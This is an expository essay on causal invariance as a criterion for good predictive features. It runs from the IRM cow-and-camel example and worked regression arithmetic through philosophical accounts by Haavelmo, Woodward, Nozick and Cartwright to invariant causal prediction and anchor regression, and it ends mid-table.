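# Causal invariance across environments as a standard for good predictive features

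## What makes a predictive feature good: the question and the terms

Causal invariance is a proposed standard for judging the features a predictive model relies on. The model uses features to predict a label, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. A feature is any quantity the model can compute from its input, such as the shape of an outline or the average colour of the background. Usually several quite different features will give the right label on most of the data. Under the invariance standard, a feature is good if its relation to the label stays the same across environments, meaning the places, times, sources and experiments the data come from. The idea comes from the study of causation, where researchers expect a cause to keep producing its effect when the circumstances around it change.

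*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment that has become a common example, in which a classifier learns to tell cows from camels. People photograph cows mostly in green pastures and camels mostly in deserts, so a neural network trained on these photographs can keep its errors low by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. Such a network fails on even an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it relies on the landscape rather than the animal.

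Arjovsky and colleagues did not train this classifier, but real systems do fail on cows on beaches. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. It labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. These are only a few examples. The paper's measured evidence comes from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. Beery and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of the animals in new pictures from those locations and 41.04% in pictures from nine other locations. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap.

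The background does not fully explain the higher error at new locations. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced the error to 8.14% at the old locations and 19.56% at the new ones, which is still more than double. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change between locations, and any of them could contribute to the gap.

Whether the green background was a good feature depends on the standard. By human judgement, a feature is good if people would accept it as a reason, and no sensible person would accept a green field as a reason to call an animal a cow. By predictive success, a feature is good if it predicts, so green was a good feature for as long as the predictions came out right. By the invariance standard, green is a bad feature because its relation to cows holds in some environments and breaks in others.

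Researchers mix these answers. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed papers that complain of models relying on the wrong correlations, and sorted the complaints into four kinds: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalize, a human would not use it, or it does social harm. Relevance and human-likeness depend on human judgement, while the invariance standard is an attempt to define failure to generalize precisely. Harm is separate, since a perfectly stable feature can also be harmful. Very few of the papers in their first sample of 65 used a formal causal definition.

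A correct answer that depends on the green background resembles a true belief held by luck. A person who reads 8:14 off a stopped clock at 8:14 believes something true, but the clock would have shown the same time at 8:15. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model with the wrong features can leave its users in a comparable position. The evidence agrees with the truth only because of circumstances that could easily have been different, which in the classifier's case are the habits of photographers.

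### The terms

The label, written Y, is what the model has to predict. It may be a human annotation, such as a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, or a measured outcome, such as the result of a biopsy on the same patient. An environment is a condition under which people collect data, and each environment has its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. For example, pastures might be the setting for 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. Out-of-distribution performance is performance on data from environments not used in training.

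Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. The trainer picks a loss, which measures how wrong a single prediction is, and looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all the training data pooled together. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, explain that a low average on enough training examples implies a low expected error on future ones, if the class of candidate models is not too rich and all examples, past and future, come independently from the same distribution. If that last assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, make the same point with the example of storks. The number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but only while conditions stay as they are, and adding storks would not raise the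 birth rate.

Pooling also discards information. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the assumption of a single distribution more nearly true, but it erases any sign of which patterns varied from writer to writer. Accuracy on a shuffled test set is therefore a poor guide to which features a model relies on. In experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure, the ICML paper *Beyond Accuracy* likewise found that high accuracy did not guarantee that a model's confident predictions were free of causally irrelevant features.

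A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each stating how that variable arises from its direct causes and some random noise. The equations run in one direction, from causes to effect. An intervention changes the equation of one variable and leaves the others as they were. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with toy data on two genes whose activity shows the same strong correlation with a bodily trait. One gene directly causes the trait, and the other only shares a common cause with it. Observational data alone cannot distinguish the two genes, but switching off the first reduces the trait, while switching off the second has no effect on it.

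The causal parents of the label are its direct causes, the variables that appear in its equation. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) relies on a property that follows almost directly from this definition. Given the values of all the parents, the label's distribution stays the same under any intervention on the other variables, as long as the label's equation is unchanged.

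A feature is invariant, or stable, if the expected label given the feature is the same in every environment under consideration. A correlation between a feature and the label is spurious if it changes across environments. Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that does not come from one variable causing the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but it is likely to be stable and could help predict tides.

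### One example in numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small model in which every quantity can be worked out by hand. It has two features, X1 and X2, and a label Y:

- X1 = Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance s
- Y = X1 + Gaussian noise with variance s
- X2 = Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

X1 is the causal parent of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y, something like a fairly precise measurement of it. The number s differs between environments, with a value of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

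Suppose first that the model may use only X1. The least-squares coefficient is the covariance of X1 and Y divided by the variance of X1. Both equal s, so the coefficient is always 1. The scatter around the line grows with s, but the expected value of Y for a given X1 is the same in every environment, which makes X1 a stable feature. Predicting Y to be X1 gives an average squared error of s, the variance of the noise in Y.

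Now let the model use both features and predict aX1 + bX2. Writing everything in terms of X1 and the two noise terms, the average squared error comes to

(1 − a − b)² s + (1 − b)² s + b².

The first term is zero when a = 1 − b. Minimizing what remains gives b = s/(s + 1), so a = 1/(s + 1). At s = 10 the coefficients on X1 and X2 are 0.09 and 0.91, and at s = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. The coefficients depend on the environment, so this regression is not stable, but the weight on X2 changes so little between the two environments that the change could easily go unnoticed with little data.

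The unstable regression is far more accurate as long as nothing else changes. Its error is s/(s + 1), or about 0.91 at s = 10, while the stable rule's error is 10, eleven times as much. Y has a variance of 20 in that environment, so X1 alone accounts for half of the variation in the label, and adding X2 raises that to about 95%.

ERM would keep X2. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments averages the error formula over s = 10 and s = 20, which is the same as setting s to 15, so the pooled regression has coefficients 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. Its error is about 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, very close to the best possible in each.

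An intervention then replaces X2's equation with a constant, as if the instrument had stuck at 0 or 100. The label's equation and X1 do not change.

| Environment | Error of the stable rule (predict X1) | Error of the pooled rule |
|---|---|---|
| s = 10, X2 working | 10 | 0.92 |
| s = 20, X2 working | 20 | 0.96 |
| s = 10, X2 stuck at 0 | 10 | 18.8 |
| s = 10, X2 stuck at 100 | 10 | 8,808 |
| s = 0.1, X2 working | 0.1 | 0.88 |

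With X2 stuck at 0, the pooled rule predicts X1/16. Its error is 10 × (15/16)² + 10, or 18.8, barely better than the 20 from always predicting zero. With X2 stuck at 100, every prediction is 93.75 higher, which adds 93.75², or about 8,789, to the error. In the last row nothing is broken, but the noise in Y has become small, so X1 is now a better guide to Y than X2 is. The pooled rule still puts nearly all its weight on X2.

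Arjovsky and colleagues judge a rule by its largest error over all the environments that might occur, including unobserved ones. They let an intervention set X2 to any value, such as a million, and they cap the noise in Y. The stable rule is then best, because its largest error equals the cap, while the error of any rule that puts weight on X2 can grow without limit. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) draws the same connection for linear models in general, where the coefficients of the causal parents minimize the worst-case squared error across environments, provided the environment does not act directly on the label.

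That result depends heavily on which environments might occur. If X2 never breaks and s never falls much below 10, the pooled rule is always better, and the stable rule's error is about eleven times as large or worse. Stability is not useful by itself. The rule that always predicts zero is perfectly stable, since it uses no feature whose relation to the label could change, but its error is 2s. Under this standard, a good feature has to predict the label and keep the same relation to it across environments.

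Whether to keep X2 can also depend on the choice of environments. In the example, s sets both the variance of X1 and the variance of the noise in Y. Suppose instead that only the variance of X1 differs between environments, while the noise in Y keeps a variance of 10 and the instrument that produces X2 works the same way everywhere. The variance of X1 enters the error formula only through the first term, which is zero at the best coefficients, so those coefficients are now 1/11 and 10/11 in every environment. The regression on both features is now stable, with an error of 0.91, and there is no longer any reason to discard X2. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) defends the use of such features, on the grounds that a noisy measurement of the label is a desirable predictor, even though it is an effect of the label, as long as the measuring device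 works identically in all environments.

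## The case for invariance as an objective standard

In the last example, whether X2 was a good feature depended on how the environments differed. This makes it less obvious why stability should count as an objective standard rather than a preference of whoever builds the model. The case for it is older than machine learning and comes partly from economics.

### Autonomous relations and interventions

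Natural scientists can often vary one factor at a time, but economists have to work from observations in which many factors move together, as the University of Oslo's *main research areas* page on Trygve Haavelmo explains. An equation can fit such observations well and still fail when a government changes its policy. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Haavelmo therefore asked how autonomous a relation is, meaning how far it still holds when other parts of the economy change.

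The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry by the philosopher James Woodward, has a pair of equations that make the idea easier to see. Suppose they describe schooling:

- schooling = 0.5 × income + other influences
- test score = 1 × income + 2 × schooling + other influences

Substituting the schooling equation into the test-score equation gives a shorter one, test score = 2 × income + other influences, which implies the same correlations. Suppose the state starts paying for everyone's schooling, so that family income no longer affects it. The long equation still holds, because income and schooling affect scores as they did before, but the coefficient on income in the short equation drops from 2 to 1. The two equations fit past data equally well, but only the long one is autonomous with respect to this policy.

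Haavelmo later remarked, in a discussion printed in the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, that what stays the same between past and future may be a parameter and not the expected value of y for a given x. In the model with X1, X2 and Y, the equation X2 = Y + noise is identical in both training environments. Yet the best prediction of Y from X2 alone multiplies X2 by 0.95 when s is 10 and by 0.98 when s is 20. X2 is therefore not an invariant feature, because the definition requires the expected label given the feature to be the same in every environment.

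Woodward (1997) argued that explanations must appeal to generalizations that are stable under certain sorts of changes, using examples from physics and econometrics. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argued that a generalization describes a causal relationship if and only if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. On this account, somebody could in principle use a causal relationship to control the effect. Interventions matter because a reliable pattern need not be causal. For example, low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so low readings reliably come before storms. But moving the needle by hand does not change the weather, so the reading does not cause the storm.

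Critics had long complained that theories of this kind tie causation too closely to people. Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993) defined a cause as an event that a free agent could bring about as an effective means to its effect. But friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, and nobody can move the plates. Menzies and Price answered that seismologists can manipulate models that resemble them. Woodward objects that small models often leave out processes that matter at full size, and that a model resembles the plates in the right way only if the same causes are at work in both. If causes are whatever people can manipulate, then invariance under interventions is also a human standard for judging features.

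Woodward's reply is to define an intervention without mentioning people. For a process to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y, it has to meet four conditions:

- It alone determines the value of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer have any influence on it.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. A drug trial violates this condition if the act of giving the pill makes patients feel better.
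- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

A person's free choice is not enough to meet these conditions. An experimenter who watches the air pressure and freely sets the needle to match it violates the third condition, and the needle will still predict storms. A natural event with the right causal history meets the conditions without human involvement, and scientists call such events natural experiments.

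The intervention need not be physically possible either. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but anything that moved the moon, such as another massive body, might also pull on the oceans. Woodward still counts the claim as causal, because Newtonian theory determines what the tides would do if only the moon's pull were different. Interventions on species are harder to define, because no one has a clear idea of what it would mean to change a raven into a kitten, and several statisticians deny that species membership can be a cause. The label in the cow example is a species, so an interventionist has to redescribe the experiment, perhaps as replacing the camel with a cow in front of the same camera.

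The reply answers the charge of anthropocentrism, but the four conditions use causal language throughout and so cannot explain causation to someone who lacks the concept. That seems tolerable for a standard meant to sort features. More important for what follows, Woodward says in the 2003 book that calling a relation invariant is incomplete until one specifies the changes under which it is invariant. His definition of "intervention" makes no reference to people, but somebody still has to say which interventions are appropriate.

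### Truth as agreement across contexts

Robert Nozick's *Invariances* (2001) makes a broader claim, about facts in general and not only causes. It argues that an objective fact is one that is invariant under all admissible transformations, such as changes of observer, units or frame of reference. The New York Review of Books illustrates the idea with temperature scales. A temperature of 20 degrees centigrade is 68 in Fahrenheit, so the number depends on the scale. But warming from 10 to 30 degrees centigrade is twice as large a change as warming from 10 to 20, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the changes are 36 and 18 degrees.

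Nozick starts from three ordinary marks of an objective fact: people can reach it from different angles, they can agree about it, and it holds whatever anyone believes or wants. He argues that invariance explains all three. On this account, a green background is a bad feature for recognizing cows because its relation to cows changes across environments, whether or not people find it a silly reason to call something a cow.

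Nozick admits that the criterion is incomplete until someone settles which transformations are admissible. Physicists face a similar worry, since a quantity might be invariant only because of conventions built into a theory. In *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention* (2007), Debs and Redhead argue that physics depends on convention but may still produce objective representations of reality.

In *Against All Likelihood*, David Lopez-Paz (2026), a researcher at Meta who co-wrote *Invariant Risk Minimization*, applies Nozick's idea to language models. These models are trained to assign high probability to the text in their training data, and he argues that such probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Improbable things happen, as when someone wins a lottery. And if a corpus repeated often enough that the capital of France is Berlin, a model trained on it would give Berlin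 a high probability, which would be correct by its training objective. A person would compare encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers, and would reject the claim if the largest source supported it and all the others contradicted it. Lopez-Paz wants to judge statements by this kind of agreement across contexts, and he sketches a procedure by which a language model could do so.

Invariance across the contexts at hand is not sufficient for truth either, although the Berlin example is persuasive. For many centuries most authorities agreed that the sun went round the earth. Agreement between sources is good evidence when they could have disagreed, but not when they all inherited the same mistake. Nozick's definition avoids this problem only by requiring invariance under all admissible transformations, which no one can check.

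Lopez-Paz says the main counterpoint is that scale makes the principle unnecessary. A model trained on enough data would encounter every correlation in every environment and would gain nothing from an explicit rule about invariance. He quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner, who similarly conceded that a complete description of all events would reduce the importance of the laws of nature. Lopez-Paz answers that the world keeps producing new environments, so models will always face some data unlike their training data. That is surely true, but it does not settle how different the new data will be, or how much a model trained on very many environments would lose by ignoring the principle.

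### Four arguments, applied to features

*Against All Likelihood* gives four arguments for linking truth to invariance, drawn mostly from physics. Lopez-Paz uses the X1 and X2 example to illustrate all four. Some of the arguments apply to learned features better than others.

The epistemological argument treats invariance as a guide to objective facts. Wigner's example is a falling body, whose motion depends on almost nothing except its initial position and velocity. Lighting and most neighbouring objects don't affect it. Physicists had to discover this, and photographing cows on beaches, in snow and in barns is a similar way to discover what a correct label depends on. The evidence is much weaker, though, because a feature that is stable in two datasets may not be stable in others, whereas physicists who show that a law keeps its form for all observers in uniform relative motion have covered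 every possible speed below that of light.

The ontological argument, that only invariant quantities are real, does not work for features. Physicists regard absolute velocity as unreal because no mechanical experiment can detect the difference when the same constant velocity is added to everything in a Newtonian system. The argument relies on transformations that leave everything observable unchanged, but moving a camera from a pasture to a beach visibly changes the picture. Grass is real even though it is a poor guide to cows, and in the numerical example X2 is just as real as X1, even when the instrument sticks. A change of environment can show that some relation is not a general law, but not that a feature is unreal.

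The pragmatist argument fits the subject best. Nozick suggests that people first cared about truth because true beliefs are useful for nearly every purpose, whereas the success of false ones is fragile. Lopez-Paz adds that most cyclists cannot draw a bicycle accurately but can predict how it will behave at different speeds and in different weather. The stable rule had the same advantage when the instrument stuck. But the argument supports stability only where conditions change. Nozick allows for a trade-off between how widely a description applies and how informative it is about any one case. In both training environments, the stable rule was much less accurate than the pooled one. Lopez-Paz concedes that there has been limited evidence that invariant risk minimization outperforms ordinary training.

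In the structural realist argument, the invariant things are relations and mechanisms. Augustin Fresnel worked out how much polarized light a surface reflects and refracts, assuming that light travelled through a mechanical ether. Physicists later gave up the ether, but Fresnel's equations also follow from Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. The argument fits the definition of an invariant feature, which concerns a relation. The variance of X1 doubled between the two training environments, but its relation to Y stayed the same.

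Yet the structural realist argument also supports using some features that the invariance standard rejects. The instrument's equation is as durable as the label's, at least until the instrument breaks, but X2 fails the standard because the expected label given X2 changes with s. Haavelmo's point about parameters applies here too. A consistent structural realist would keep the instrument's equation and try to estimate s in each new environment, which would make X2 useful again. A separate problem is that if the label is a human annotation, the annotators are part of the mechanism that produces it, so a relation may be stable because they share a habit.

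### Stable relations that are not causal

Much of the standard's appeal comes from the assumption that stable relations are causal. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (2003), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright set out to prove when this assumption holds. She considers only deterministic systems with linear laws, and assumes, among other things, that two quantities have a fixed numerical relation only if causal laws imply it.

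Her first result concerns variation in the laws themselves. A causal system's laws change when one of its variables is fixed at some value instead of being determined by its usual laws. An equation that is true in the original system states a causal law if and only if it stays true under every such change to the variables on its right-hand side, whether they are fixed one at a time or in combination.

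An equation can be invariant without being a causal law if the laws stay the same and only the values of the variables change, as they do from one day to the next. Every true equation then passes the test of invariance. Bell and Wang's example of tides and moonlight shows this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the moon's phase determines both quantities by linear laws, with tidal range equal to 3 times some measure of the phase and the brightness of the night equal to 2 times the same measure. Tidal range is then always 1.5 times brightness. That equation is true every night, but it is not a causal law. Floodlights on the beach would break it, because they would change the brightness without affecting the tide.

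For systems whose laws stay fixed, Cartwright replaces invariance with a different test. Each candidate cause must have its own independent source of variation. The equation must then correctly predict how the effect differs between two situations that differ only in one of these sources. If cloud independently influences brightness, the tide equation fails because it predicts a smaller tide under a thicker cloud. The test is hard to use because every other source of variation must stay constant, including unknown ones, and checking the predictions usually requires already knowing how the candidate causes affect each other.

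Both of Cartwright's results require only variation of the right kind, whether or not anyone manipulates anything to produce it, so she considers the emphasis on manipulation misplaced except as a fallible method. This goes a step further than Woodward in answering the charge of anthropocentrism. Most collections of data don't guarantee such variation. Moving from one set of camera traps to another, for example, changes several things at once, and those changes may not be of a kind that would separate causes from other stable correlates. Cartwright admits that she does not know how to tell, in a real experiment, whether a procedure changes the laws or only the values. Her separate chapter *Causality, Invariance, and Policy* argues that the kind of invariance economists use supports predictions about manipulation, while a standard kind now popular in philosophy does not.

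A causal feature can also fail to be invariant. The moon's phase is a cause of tidal range, but the same phase goes with a range of many metres in Canada's Bay of Fundy and well under a metre on most Mediterranean coasts. The expected tidal range given the phase varies across coasts because the shape of the sea basin is another cause. The result of Peters and colleagues in the previous section applies to all the causal parents taken together and does not guarantee invariance for one parent used alone.

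If the aim is prediction, the standard should accept moonlight as a feature for predicting tides wherever the relation holds. A forecaster who does not alter the light does not need a causal link. The standard should reject the feature in cloudy seasons and lit harbours, where the relation fails. If the aim is to control the tides, moonlight is useless everywhere. Accepting it for prediction means giving up the claim that a stable feature is a causal one. The definition of an invariant feature supports only the weaker claim that the relation is stable across a stated set of environments.

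### Human-like strategies

Advocates differ somewhat on what invariance is for. Lopez-Paz has also written a book, *The Invariance Principle* (2026), built on the axiom that one should frame a problem so that its answer matches across circumstances. The publisher's description on the Penguin Random House site promises AI systems "exhibiting human-like performance by following human-like strategies". Promotional copy is weak evidence of an author's views, but Lopez-Paz makes a similar argument in *Against All Likelihood*, that many rules can match human performance on the training data and only one follows the human-like strategy that generalizes as intended.

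If the aim is for models to use human reasons, invariance is a means to that aim, and people judge whether a model has achieved it. A stable feature that no person would use would then be a failure, although it would pass Nozick's test and meet the definition of an invariant feature. Aiming for human reasons and aiming for invariance agree only if human reasons are the stable ones. There is some reason to expect this in ordinary perception. Nozick thinks that the search for objective facts starts from the invariances that evolution has shaped people to notice, and a person who recognizes cows by their shape will recognize them on a beach. But for Nozick this is only where the search starts, and physics has since moved far from it. People do not perceive the space-time interval, for example, which is the kind of quantity he counts as objective.

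## Invariant causal prediction: testing which variables stay stable

Peters and colleagues proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP), a procedure for finding stable relations in measurements from a few environments without a theory of how the measurements arose. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether a variable looks like a sensible reason for the label. Interventions on variables other than the label do not change the label's distribution given all its causal parents, so the full set of parents must be among the sets of variables whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. ICP finds all such sets and reports only the variables they have in common.

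### The procedure and an example

The data are a table of cases. Each case has a value of Y, the values of some candidate variables and a note of its environment. The basic version assumes that Y depends linearly on its causes. The analyst chooses an error rate α, such as 5%, and then goes through every subset of the candidates, including the empty one:

1. Regress Y on the variables in the subset.
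2. Test the hypothesis that the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same in all environments. A residual is the actual value of Y minus the predicted one.
3. Keep the subset unless the test rejects the hypothesis at level α.

The method outputs the variables that appear in every kept subset. For the empty subset, the regression always predicts the average of Y, so the test compares the distribution of Y itself across environments.

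Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test. The slower one leaves out one environment at a time, fits the regression to the others and checks whether its errors on the left-out environment are larger than chance would explain. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the rest. This version does not account for the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients, so it is approximate.

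To illustrate the procedure, let X1 have variance a, let Y = X1 + noise of variance 1, and let X2 = Y + noise of variance b, with all the noise Gaussian. X1 is the only causal parent of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. The table gives the regression results for four possible environments, assuming enough data to make sampling error negligible.

| Variables used | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 4, b = 4 | a = 1, b = 4 | a = 4, b = 1 |
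|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| X1 | coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| X2 | coefficient 0.67, residual variance 0.67 | 0.56, 2.22 | 0.33, 1.33 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| X1 and X2 | coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5, 0.5 |

Suppose the analyst has data from the environments (1, 1) and (4, 4). Only the row for X1 is the same in both, so ICP keeps only {X1} and outputs X1, which is correct.

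Now suppose the environments are (1, 1) and (1, 4), so that only the noise in X2 differs. The row for X1 is still the same in both, but so is the row with no variables, because nothing that affects Y has changed. ICP keeps both {X1} and the empty set, which have no variable in common, so its output is empty and would remain so with more data from these environments.

An empty output is reasonable here even though X1 causes Y, because these two environments would look exactly the same if Y caused X1, with Y having variance 2 and X1 equal to half of Y plus noise of variance 0.5. Naming X1 as a cause would therefore be a guess. The reversed model fails in the environments (1, 1) and (4, 4) because it would require the variance of Y to change without any cause among the measured variables.

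With the environments (1, 1) and (4, 1), ICP keeps both {X1} and {X1, X2} and outputs their intersection, X1. The regression on both variables is also stable and has half the error of the regression on X1 alone. ICP therefore outputs a list of causes, and the best set of variables for predicting Y may be larger.

### What ICP guarantees

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable in the output is a causal parent of Y. The set of all true parents is one of the subsets tested, and its relation to Y is the same in every environment, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. When the test accepts this set, the output contains only parents, because the output is the intersection of all accepted sets.

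The guarantee requires only that the test keep the true set of parents, so the threshold doesn't need to be stricter even though 20 candidate variables give more than a million subsets to test. Wrongly keeping another subset can only shorten the output, and wrongly discarding one cannot add a non-parent as long as the true set is kept. By the same reasoning, the analyst can get a range for each coefficient by taking the union of its confidence intervals across all the kept subsets. These ranges contain the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

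The guarantee covers false inclusions but not omissions, so a procedure that always returned the empty set would also satisfy it. With a single environment, ICP finds nothing because the empty set always passes the invariance test. Adding environments may increase but never reduce the number of parents that ICP could find with unlimited data.

Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear systems with Gaussian noise, intervening on each variable other than Y separately, at least once, is enough to find all the parents of Y. A single second environment is also enough if it changes the noise in all those variables at once, by random amounts. For some causal structures, one intervention on a well-chosen parent is enough. An intervention on an effect of Y only rules out that effect as a parent, which is why the analyst learned nothing about X1 from the environments (1, 1) and (1, 4).

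ICP can miss causes even when the experimenter intervenes on every predictor. Suppose Y = U + V + noise and V = −U + noise, where the noise in U and V has the same distribution. The experimenter sets U to 0 in one environment, sets V to 0 in another, and changes nothing in a third. The sum U + V has the same distribution in all three, so Y does too. The empty set of predictors therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP misses both causes. This result depends on 0 being exactly the average value of both variables, and the theorem excludes it by requiring the experimenter to choose some other value.

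Peters and colleagues compared ICP with ordinary regression and several methods that reconstruct causal graphs, using 100 kinds of random linear system and 1,000 simulated datasets for each. ICP's rate of false inclusions stayed at or below the promised 5%, while the other methods' error rates reached 40% or more in some settings. ICP was less successful at recovering exactly the right set of parents. It was the best method for this in 23 of the 100 settings, while LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

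### The assumptions and what happens without them

The basic version relies on these assumptions:

- No environment changes the equation for Y or the distribution of its noise. Environments may act on any other variable.
- No hidden variable affects both Y and one of its parents, since the noise in Y would then not be independent of the parents.
- Y depends linearly on its parents, and for the slower test the noise is Gaussian.
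- Y has no influence on its own causes through a feedback loop.

The analyst does not need to know which variables an environment acted on, how strongly, or what the causal graph looks like. Merging two environments by mistake does not break the guarantee, although ICP may then find fewer parents. However, the division into environments must not depend on Y.

The definition of an invariant feature concerns only the expected label, but ICP also requires constant noise. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in Y has twice the variance in the second environment, so ICP rejects {X1}. It also rejects the other three subsets and returns nothing, although X1 is a stable feature and the only cause of Y.

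When an environment acts directly on Y, usually no subset of variables passes the test, so ICP finds no causes, though it still avoids false claims. If the analyst believes that at most a small number of environments affect Y directly, ICP can instead keep any subset that is stable in all but that number of environments.

Hidden common causes can lead ICP to make mistakes, but Peters and colleagues show that, given enough data and unless effects happen to cancel exactly, its output still contains only direct or indirect causes of Y and none of its effects. In their example, X2 is the only observed parent, and ICP returns X1, which affects Y indirectly. A version of ICP for hidden variables no longer requires the residuals to be independent of the predictors, only to have the same distribution in every environment. Regression then no longer gives the right coefficients, so the method has to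 search for them, and the time a brute-force search takes generally grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Genes and pupils

The main test on real data used the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the activity of each gene in turn as the label, with the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. They could check a predicted cause by looking at the strain that lacked that gene, but only if they hadn't used that strain to make the prediction. They therefore split the deletion strains into three blocks and looked for causes among the genes deleted in one block, using data from the other two. They also left out the strain that lacked the gene used as the label, since deleting that gene is an intervention on the label.

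For example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies much more in the deletion strains than in ordinary yeast, so the empty set fails the test. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference between the two environments is no longer significant, so the set containing only YPL273W passes.

Testing every subset of 6,170 genes is impossible, as 30 variables already have more than a billion subsets. For each label, the researchers therefore used a standard regression method to pick ten candidates, then used ICP to test sets of up to three of them. They kept only very strong results that identified a single cause and had at least one subset that fit the data well. That left eight pairs of genes that they could check against the deletion strains. A pair counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the other gene's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its values in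 ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs meet this criterion, so guessing would get fewer than one of eight right on average.

Six of the eight pairs were correct. Random guessing would get four or fewer right 99.9% of the time. Four other methods, two based on causal graphs and two on correlation, each got one or two of their eight top-ranked pairs right.

Eight predictions are not many, and the hit rate depends on the settings. With a looser requirement on fit, the same test made 21 predictions and got 9 right, while the slower test got 6 of 7 right. Every variant the researchers tried did much better than chance, even though the assumptions of linearity and no hidden causes are probably false for yeast. The deletions confirm only that one gene influences another, perhaps through several others, whereas ICP claims to identify direct causes when its assumptions hold.

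The second application used observational data on 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools, and the label is whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. Peters and colleagues split the pupils into two environments at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles. Distance was measured before any degree was earned, so it cannot be an effect of the degree. Of the 8,192 subsets of 13 recorded attributes, 1,565 passed the test. Only two attributes had a clear effect in the combined intervals: a higher score on an achievement test raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Both results are plausible, but there is no randomized experiment to check them against.

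### The worst case and anchor regression

ICP is designed to find causes, which can also help someone who only wants to predict. If interventions can set the predictors to any value, the causal rule has the smallest worst-case error, as the first section explained. In the example with X1 and X2, that error is always 1, while the error of any other weighting of the two variables can grow without limit.

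Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) stress in *Anchor regression* that this protection can reduce accuracy. Real disturbances are seldom unlimited, and on undisturbed data the causal rule usually predicts worse than ordinary regression, sometimes much worse. In the environment (1, 1), the causal rule's error is twice that of the regression on both variables. Some methods therefore predict with the most accurate invariant set, which in the environments (1, 1) and (4, 1) would also include X2.

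Anchor regression makes the trade-off adjustable. It needs a variable A, the anchor, that varies in the training data and that no other variable in the system influences. The environment itself can serve as the anchor. With all variables measured from their averages, the method chooses the coefficients b that minimize

E[((I − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²].

Here E is the average over the training data, Y − Xᵀb is the residual, and P_A replaces a quantity by its best linear prediction from A. When A records the environment, P_A turns each residual into the average residual of its environment, and I − P_A gives the deviation from that average. The first term therefore measures the scatter of the residuals within environments, and the second measures how far the average residual in each environment is from zero. The number γ sets the weight of the second term.

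At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. At γ = 0 it ignores differences between environments. As γ grows without limit, it makes the average error in each environment as close to zero as possible. The coefficients then approach the causal ones if A affects Y only through X and varies X enough to separate the effects of its variables. Economists call this limit instrumental variables regression.

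Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with one predictor and a hidden common cause H. A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X = A + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise, where H and the noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but ordinary regression gives 1.67 because H raises both X and Y. The formula gives a coefficient of (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the expected squared error of four versions when an intervention replaces A in the equation for X with a fixed shift.

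| Version | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| γ = 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
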